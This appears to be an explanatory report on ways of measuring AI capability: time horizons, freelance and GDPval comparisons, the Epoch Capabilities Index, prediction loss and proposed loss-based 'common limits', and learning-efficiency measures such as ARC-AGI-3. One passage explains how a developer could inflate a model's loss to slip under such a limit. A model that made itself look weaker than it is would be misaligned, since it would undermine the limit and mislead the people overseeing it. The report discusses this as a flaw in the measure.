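Doubling times fell from about seven months to about four around 2024, which many people took as a sign that AI progress was accelerating. The Forum post suggests that part of the drop may have come from how METR assembled its tasks. About a quarter of the tasks are actions that take only seconds, and METR wrote these separately from most of the longer tasks. Models moved from the short set to the long set at about the time their progress seemed to speed up.

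The longer tasks probably show larger differences between models. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps, so a small gain in reliability per step becomes a large gain on the whole task. A model that improved steadily would then gain slowly on the short set and quickly on the long one, and the chart would bend upwards where the two sets meet.

If we change the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed, its horizon falls by about a quarter, even though its record has improved. This happens because one curve has to fit both sets of tasks, and perfect results on the short tasks make that curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This supports the explanation above and suggests that one slope can't describe both sets.

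The post doesn't claim that this is conclusive. It is also hard to test, because early models fail nearly all the long tasks, which leaves little to compare with later progress on the same set. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found an acceleration in three measures, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in 2024 in its own index of many benchmarks, though the post suggests that new tests of reasoning caused a similar distortion there.

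METR had accepted part of the premise seven months before the post appeared. In its January 2026 announcement, it said that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are included. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. On its web page, it defends the exponential trend as a much better fit than a straight line, but that comparison is about how the horizon grows over time and doesn't settle how horizons relate to ability.

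Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch may also explain the supposed acceleration, because the best models crossed it during that period, going from horizons of a few minutes in 2023 to about an hour by early 2025. It can't explain the even faster growth since then, from an hour to 27 hours. However, the harder tasks that METR added in November create another join, so the 3.6-month figure deserves the same scrutiny. I am quite confident that growth is rapid, but much less confident about the exact timing of any change in its pace.

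### Comparing finished work with a professional's

Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks have complete instructions and results that a program can check. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) instead tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. An agent gets the same brief and files as the freelancer, and it gets credit for a project only if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's.

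When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise is large, but it looks more sudden than it was because the index gives no credit for partly completed projects. If every project consisted of ten steps that all had to succeed, the score would rise from 2.5% to 41.3% as reliability per step rose from about 69% to 92%. Even at 69%, an agent would typically do most of a project adequately, but a client who needed the whole project could not use the work.

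OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks resembling their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed them. Other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the human's without knowing which was which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. These figures are at least a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do.

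In the autumn of 2025, AI seemed to be nearly level with professionals on GDPval and almost useless on freelance projects. Both results could be right, because the tasks differ. Most GDPval tasks involve producing a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and they come with the background a person would need. Many freelance projects require a working game or a 3D drawing of a building, where an agent has to notice what looks wrong, and vision is one of the models' weak points. The freelance projects are also larger, so there are more ways to fail.

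Neither percentage is a fraction of human level, because AI could be as good as the human professionals without scoring 100%. If a second, equally good freelancer redid all the projects and evaluators always had a preference, they would prefer the second version about half the time, so a score of 50% could already mean equality. In GDPval, a model as good as the professionals would score somewhat over 50%, because ties count in its favour. To interpret 41.3%, we would need to know how often one professional's work matches or beats another's.

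Both measures also give an AI system little credit for doing better than a professional, because a brilliant design and an adequate one each count as one success. The measures are therefore good for judging whether AI can replace a piece of professional work, but their scores will level off near the maximum as AI passes the professionals, even if it keeps improving.

### Horizons on work inside AI companies

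A company's records of its own AI use come closer to ordinary work than any benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about how their staff use AI. He compared the length of task that models completed 80% of the time inside each company with the length METR-style extrapolations would suggest for the same models. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than those observed at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google.

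A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. If horizons on real work were growing equally fast, they would stay about 18 months behind the charts. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

The long horizons in his comparison are his reconstructions from other benchmark scores, not METR's own measurements, so some of the gap may come from the reconstruction. Staff may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate on tasks of any given length. But METR's own caveats give us reason to expect a large gap. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

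### Economic results as the measure

To judge how much AI matters, we could skip measuring its ability and look at its effect on the economy. The Forum post favours economic measures mainly because people can easily see why they matter. Someone who hears that a model's horizon has reached a year may reasonably ask why they should care, but they wouldn't need to ask that if unemployment doubled. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the new model is.

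However, AI's ability is only loosely connected to its economic results. While time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed them by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%. Around the same time, some programmers stopped writing code by hand, but the models involved were on the existing trend in the horizon chart.

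The mismatch has several possible explanations. Programmers may have used the early gains to make their work more pleasant rather than to produce more. They may also have enjoyed feeling faster without getting much more done. Or earlier models may already have been good enough, but it took time for companies to build convenient tools and for people to change their habits. In that case, an economic measure would have dated the advance to when people adopted the models, months after the models could do the work.

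Economic figures can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose human translators sell 1,000 translations a year at $100 each, and AI then supplies 10,000 equally good ones at $1 each. People get ten times as much translation, but sales fall from $100,000 to $10,000. Investment can instead overstate what AI does, because investors can spend heavily on expectations alone. The post notes that AI companies' revenue and investment were growing roughly exponentially while any effect on employment remained hard to see. Someone could therefore argue that AI had transformed the economy, or that it had not, by choosing which figures to cite.

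If a finance ministry wants to know what AI has done so far, these problems are manageable and economic results are the right measure. Those results are much less useful as a warning, because a company could automate most of its own AI research before the effects appeared in any national statistics. A safety rule that waited for those effects to appear would apply too late. A horizon measured on the relevant tasks gives a better warning, even with its wide error bars, because it can rise before anyone has put the model to use.

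## Scores fitted to models' results, and prediction loss

Unlike exam scores, time horizons and finished projects, two other measures don't require a comparison with people. A latent capability score is a single number that a statistical model infers from a system's results on many benchmarks. Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Both can keep tracking progress after AI has passed the best human, but neither by itself shows which value corresponds to human performance.

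### One scale from many benchmarks

The best-known latent capability score is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmarks. Floor and ceiling effects make any single benchmark unsuitable for this. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

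Ho and colleagues assume that every score follows one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The logistic function σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with α = 1. Inverting the equation converts these scores to log-odds of ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 and ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. The stronger model is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the weaker one is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart, because at a higher α a smaller difference in capability produces the same difference in scores.

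The same arithmetic can compare models that have not taken the same test. If the difficulty of that first benchmark is set at 0, the two models are at 2 and −1. The stronger one then scores 27% on a harder benchmark, also with α = 1, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 3. If a newer model scores 88% on it, that model is at 5, six units above the weakest. Giving both of those models either benchmark would have shown much less about the gap between them, because the weakest would score about 2% on the hard one and the newest would score over 99% on the easy one.

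Nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so a computer program adjusts all the values of C, D and α together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). One of the original units equals about 24 points on the published index.

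### Recent values

Epoch AI gives these scores for some of the models that were the best of their time:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
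| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The best score rose by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by about 14 afterwards. Ivanov's November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, puts Epoch's trend at 16.6 points a year. The intervals for the last two models in the table overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the index which is better.

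A gain of 14 points is about 0.6 of the original units. It would take a model from 50% to 64% on a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope, and from 50% to 91% on one four times as steep. This explains how a new test can go from hard to nearly saturated in a year while the index rises in a straight line.

Ho and colleagues accept that a single number leaves out a lot about a model. They chose one for simplicity and then checked how well it predicted benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, it explained about 81% of the variation on average. The errors showed some differences between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses pictures. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

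### Where people would go on the scale

The index isn't capped at human level, so a model's score can keep rising even after it outperforms every mathematician, as long as some benchmark still has problems it can't solve. But an ECI of 162 doesn't show whether a model is below, at or above human level, because Epoch's list contains only AI models, and nobody seems to have published a human score on the index.

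Researchers could place people on this scale by giving a stated group the same benchmarks and finding the value of C that best fits their scores. But the difficulties come from models' results and may not hold for people. Suppose that models find a test of counting objects in pictures exactly as hard as a test of advanced mathematics, and both have a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1. If people score 91% on the pictures and 10% on the mathematics, the first result puts them at 5.3 and the second at 0.8. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so the two placements are about eight years of AI progress apart. Researchers could average them, but the result would depend on the mix of tests, as Majumdar's averages do.

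Ho and colleagues suggest two other ways to give the numbers meaning. One is to use familiar models as landmarks and describe an advance as, say, half the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This requires no human data, but people's impressions of that step are vague. The other is to convert capability into METR's time horizons, with which it correlates well (R² = 0.85):

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

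GPT-5's capability of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured. This conversion relates the index to human working time, but it is subject to all the problems with METR's human timings.

### What fixes the size of a step

People mostly use the index to say how fast AI is improving, which requires each point on the index to represent the same amount of improvement. The first objection is that this holds only because of the curve Ho and colleagues assumed, and other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well. Raising a score from 99% to 99.9% is 2.3 times as large an improvement as raising it from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but only 1.25 times as large on a curve based on the normal distribution. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine the order of the models but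 not the distances between them.

The choice between these two curves probably makes little difference to the broad trend, because most of the information comes from benchmarks on which a model scores somewhere in the middle. Ho and colleagues justify their choice by noting that scores generally follow a rough S-shape as computing power grows or time passes. That supports using some S-shaped curve, but not the particular one that sets the units. Epoch accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. It still maintains that equal steps on the index are equal steps in capability, a claim the benchmark data cannot confirm.

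Another problem is that researchers design new benchmarks around the models available at the time, since a test that every model passes or fails isn't useful. If AI progress slowed while each new benchmark separated models over a narrower range of ability, scores on the newest benchmarks would still climb quickly, and progress could look steady. The fitted slopes are meant to correct for this, but they can do so reliably only if every benchmark follows the same curve. Ho and colleagues also had only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They warn that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet done well.

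The mix of benchmarks can also give some skills more weight in the overall score. Suppose a new model improves by one unit in reasoning and 0.2 units in everything else. If half the benchmarks test reasoning, its overall score rises by about 0.6. If 80% of them do, it rises by about 0.84, so the same model appears to have made 40% more progress. Many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning came out around 2024, just as developers began training models to reason. Some or all of the index's acceleration that year could therefore be due to the change in the mix of benchmarks.

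Epoch AI's main reply is that the acceleration also appeared in other measures. But Epoch found no sign of it in WeirdML V2, a programming benchmark where a straight line fitted progress best. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. That may well be right, but it would mean that AI improved faster at the things developers were training it for, which is a narrower claim than an acceleration in overall capability.

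Some independent evidence supports the index. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a capability measure from a different set of benchmarks, and it correlated at 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. The two measures also gave similar growth rates for the best models between March 2024 and October 2026, at 1.24 and 1.16 standard deviations a year. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because any two measures that rank models similarly will correlate highly. Still, both sets of benchmarks come from the same period and could share the same bias.

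A late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, separates OpenAI's models from Anthropic's. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If new benchmarks had just stretched the scale, Anthropic's improvement should also have appeared to speed up in 2024. A tilt towards reasoning in the scores could still explain the difference, because OpenAI had reasoning models first. The comment also questions the popular view that Anthropic's improvement sped up because AI agents were helping with research. Anthropic may just have started large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. If so, the 2025 speed-up is much weaker evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

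### Prediction loss and perplexity

Measuring prediction loss doesn't require choosing benchmarks, though the result still depends on which text is used. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln(p). The loss is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows as p falls, so it is large when the model was confident in a different token.

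Suppose a model gives the correct next token these probabilities at four points in a text:

| Probability given to the actual token | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0.22 |
| 10% | 2.30 |
| Average | 1.15 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here e^1.15 or about 3.2. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among roughly three equally likely tokens. Researchers often quote the loss instead and call it "log-perplexity". Lower values of either measure mean better predictions.

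On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for using prediction loss as a shared measure of AI progress. According to Pachocki, most of AI developers' techniques harness the intelligence that comes from training one very good predictor. Predicting text is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, because a file takes less space if it uses short codes for whatever the model expects. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 in 2026, so the same text would take about 23% less space when compressed with the newer model.

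OpenAI measures prediction loss on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
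| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

The steps in loss look tiny next to the changes in what the models could do. Loss is an exact quantity with a true zero, but we can't tell from the number 0.76 that a model will start solving open mathematical problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), said that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Pachocki himself doesn't know which abilities the next window will bring. The loss can't reach zero, because no one could predict every name a programmer will choose. Nobody knows how low it can go on OpenAI's code, so we can't say what fraction of the possible progress has already happened.

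The best evidence for loss as a measure of ability comes from Du and colleagues. They found that models with the same loss performed similarly on tests, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. But these models all had the same design, were trained on the same kind of text, and were tested without further training. Comparisons between finished products from different companies meet none of these conditions.

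### A sevenfold acceleration

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to those figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration is surprising because each doubling of computing power usually lowers the loss by less than the one before.

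A model at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months if the new rate continues, but would take about three years at the old rate.

The acceleration may be partly a recovery from an unusually slow period. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining (the text-prediction stage of training), then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw treats this as the default explanation, and it fits the timing well. If gw is right, the average fall of roughly 0.06 a year, from 0.99 to 0.76 over about four years, is probably a better guide to the future than 0.156.

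The measurement could also be at fault. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text. The blog also suggests that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, but that change can't explain the bend because it came with GPT-4o, nearly two years earlier.

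The ECI shows no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens. Loss measures a single prediction, whereas most of the benchmark results come from models that reason at length before answering. A new model could therefore be much better at predicting the next token but gain less than its predecessors from reasoning. METR offered this as a hypothesis in a research note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

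### Loss as a limit on AI development

Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published its loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

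The main limitation of prediction loss is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, with scores on an index that Anthropic maintains. This report adds Epoch's scores for the same models as a check.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
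| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but they are about 14 points apart on Epoch's index, which is about a year of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores well below it on both indexes. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his point doesn't depend on Anthropic's index, because Epoch's scores show nearly the same pattern.

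Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights (the trained values inside the network) and predicted each one's ECI from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (95% interval: 35% to 75%) of the 13.3-point yearly trend for the best such models. If this finding also applies to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably spend more on reinforcement learning. Another of Kaplan's three drawbacks is that this shift could itself be dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes his warning that it "may be a more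 dangerous path".

Loss is also easy to game. A developer subject to a limit would want its model's loss to look high. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.68 learned to put 10% of its probability on meaningless symbols, which other software then removed from its output. The probability of every real token would fall by a tenth, and the loss would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, to 0.785. The model would now look weaker than the model with a loss of 0.76, though users would see no difference. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

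Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, the loss is 1.39. If another model splits the same word in two and gives each half a probability of 50%, the word is just as probable, but the loss per token is 0.69. Measuring loss per letter would fix this, and Ivanov made a similar correction. But each company also tests on its own private code, some of which may be easier to predict. Kaplan therefore thinks only the slopes of the companies' curves are comparable, and even these could differ if one company's code is more repetitive.

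A shared private test set, run by an outside evaluator, would solve most of the comparison problem and make some kinds of gaming harder. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan raised the idea of outside checks, while neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by Altman and Brockman did. Kaplan also wants to track other things, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already said the limits should rest on perplexity "and other measurements", so he and Kaplan seem to disagree more about how much weight to give prediction loss than about whether to combine measures.

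### People as text predictors

Loss can be compared with human performance because researchers have measured how well people predict text. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess English text one letter at a time and recorded how many guesses each letter took. He estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per letter for a reader who has seen the previous 100 letters. A bit is the unit of loss when it is calculated with base-2 logarithms. Guessing at random among 26 letters and a space would give a loss of 4.75 bits per letter. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next letter, which also showed how confident they were, and got about 1.3 bits.

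Shannon, Cover and King were trying to measure English, and people were the best predictors they had, but language models now predict better. In 2022, Redwood Research tested people and language models on the same web text, and people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, both at guessing the next token and in perplexity. The test probably understates what people know, because they have no practice at giving probabilities to thousands of possible tokens. But the gap was large enough that current models, which predict far better than the small GPT-3, are very likely well past human level at predicting text.

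Human performance on this scale can therefore be measured, but it is nearly useless for judging how close AI is to human level in anything else. AI passed it when GPT-3 could do only very basic arithmetic. A programmer who had never seen OpenAI's code would probably be worse than GPT-3.5 at predicting its next token, but could still fix bugs in it that GPT-3.5 could not.

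## Measuring the ability to learn

Exam scores, time horizons and prediction loss all measure what a system can already do. Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to learn or adapt, and that existing skill is a poor guide to it. A chess program can beat every living player and still be unable to learn draughts. These researchers' definitions are meant to apply to any possible mind, so in principle they could replace human intelligence as the standard.

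### A sum over every possible environment

Shane Legg, who had earlier suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, and

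- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far;
- μ is one environment, such as a maze, a card game or a simulated market;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.

K is an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. For example, a simple environment with K = 3 has a weight of 2⁻³ = 0.125, while a complex one with K = 10 has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

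| | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complex environment | Universal intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.063 |

Agent A scores about twice as high as agent B, even though A fails completely in the complex environment. The simple environment counts 128 times as much, so mastering the complex one adds less to an agent's score than earning another 1% of the reward in the simple one.

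The full measure is less lopsided than this, because there are far more complex environments than simple ones. Together, 128 environments with K = 10 would have the same weight as one with K = 3, and an agent that did well in all of them would have to be adaptable. But the weights add up to a finite total, so beyond some level of complexity, all the remaining environments combined add almost nothing to the score. A program of 125 characters is 1,000 bits long, which gives its environment a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. A realistic simulation of a law office would need a much longer program, so success there would hardly affect the score.

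Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent that follows the razor will expect 2, 4, 6 to continue with 8, and will do well in environments with simple rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to the razor, with good reason. The razor is advice about what to believe, but Legg and Hutter use it to set how much success in each environment counts. Someone could follow the razor in science and still think running a hospital should count for more than winning a trivial game.

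The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. A different language might have a short command for the complex environment but need a long program for the simple one. If the two lengths swapped, agent B would score about 0.125 and agent A about 0.001. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any agent a computer could run, however foolish, some choice of language gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

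### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can find the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can keep getting closer to the answer, but nobody can tell how close it is. Legg and Veness approximated the measure by generating random programs in one very simple language, running the agent in each resulting environment and averaging its rewards. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments count for more, as the measure requires. The method ranked a handful of learning algorithms sensibly, but its results still depend on the language.

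José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test that people and animals could also take. As the AGI Society describes it, their "anytime" test generates interactive environments automatically and suits agents of different levels and speeds. It replaces K with a measure that a computer can calculate, and adjusts the environments' difficulty to how well the agent is doing. Testers can stop at any time, though a longer test gives a better estimate.

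In 2011 a team that included both researchers gave a simplified version to 20 people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm that updates a table of how well each action has worked. The people and the algorithm got similar scores, but hardly anyone would conclude that Q-learning had reached human level. The environments were probably too simple, and too unlike anything people normally deal with, for them to use most of their abilities. A test that doesn't favour people may therefore miss much of what we mean by human intelligence.

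### Skill relative to experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher, kept the human reference on purpose. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argues that skill alone is a bad measure because developers can buy it. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice, a system can become very good at a task without being able to handle anything new. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to what it started with and what it experienced. Leaving out several terms, his formula is roughly

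intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge a system has before it starts learning the task, and experience is what it encounters while learning. Generalization difficulty is how much the final test differs from that experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 1, and both start with 2 units of priors. If one needs 8 units of experience and the other needs 998, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.001, though an ordinary benchmark would rate them the same.

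These quantities are defined by the lengths of programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. Chollet's practical solution was to build tests on which everyone has roughly the same relevant priors. Testers can't remove what people are born knowing, so he chose that as the common starting point. Psychologists call it core knowledge, and it includes the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be symmetrical or inside one another. He also thought that intelligence is meaningful only relative to a range of tasks, and that for general AI the relevant range is that of human tasks.

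*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) accepts these priors as reasonable but points out how hard it is to weigh innate structure against experience when comparing two agents. Language models make this harder. A model's training could count as priors, because it comes before the test, or as experience, because the model learned from data. A model that learns a new game in 20 moves is five times as efficient as a person who needs 100 if we count only the moves, but it may be far less efficient if we count all of its training, because it has read so much more than the person beforehand.

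One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is only that. We would probably still call a wise old judge intelligent if she had become slow to learn new things.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced ARC, a set of puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

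Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, players have to discover that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

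To check that two games were different, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models, and 55 are for a competition with stricter secrecy. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. ARC Prize had found signs that developers' training data covered the earlier puzzles. When a version of Google's Gemini 3 was given a puzzle as plain numbers, it correctly referred to the colours ARC uses for them, though nobody had told it which number stood for which colour.

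The score for a level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (human baseline / actions taken)²

| Actions compared with the human baseline | Level score |
| --- | --- |
| The same | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |
| Ten times as many | 1% |

In practice, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the human median number of actions. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game makes up a third of the total score. A player who beats the baseline by a wide margin gets only a small bonus, which can offset a weaker level but can't raise the score for a game above 100%. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

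### What 100% means for a person

ARC Prize paid more than 450 members of the public to play games at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game. Each person had one attempt at a game and no instructions. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The baseline was originally the second-best player's number of actions, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this made the score too sensitive to one person's lucky guess.

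According to ARC Prize, people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. On the public games, which are easier, the published counts add up to 145 solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, but the estimate is consistent with how often people failed.

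A score of 100% therefore describes a player who finishes every level of every game as efficiently as the typical person who got that far. Probably very few people could do this, for the same reason that few people are above the median on every one of ten faculties. The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their statistics to get a striking result. It also complains that the scoring can't register superhuman performance. The accusation of p-hacking seems too harsh, since ARC Prize published both its method and the number of solutions for each public game. But the complaint about the headline is fair. ARC Prize could have reported 48% for humans and under 1% for AI in the same table, which is still a very large gap.

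### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

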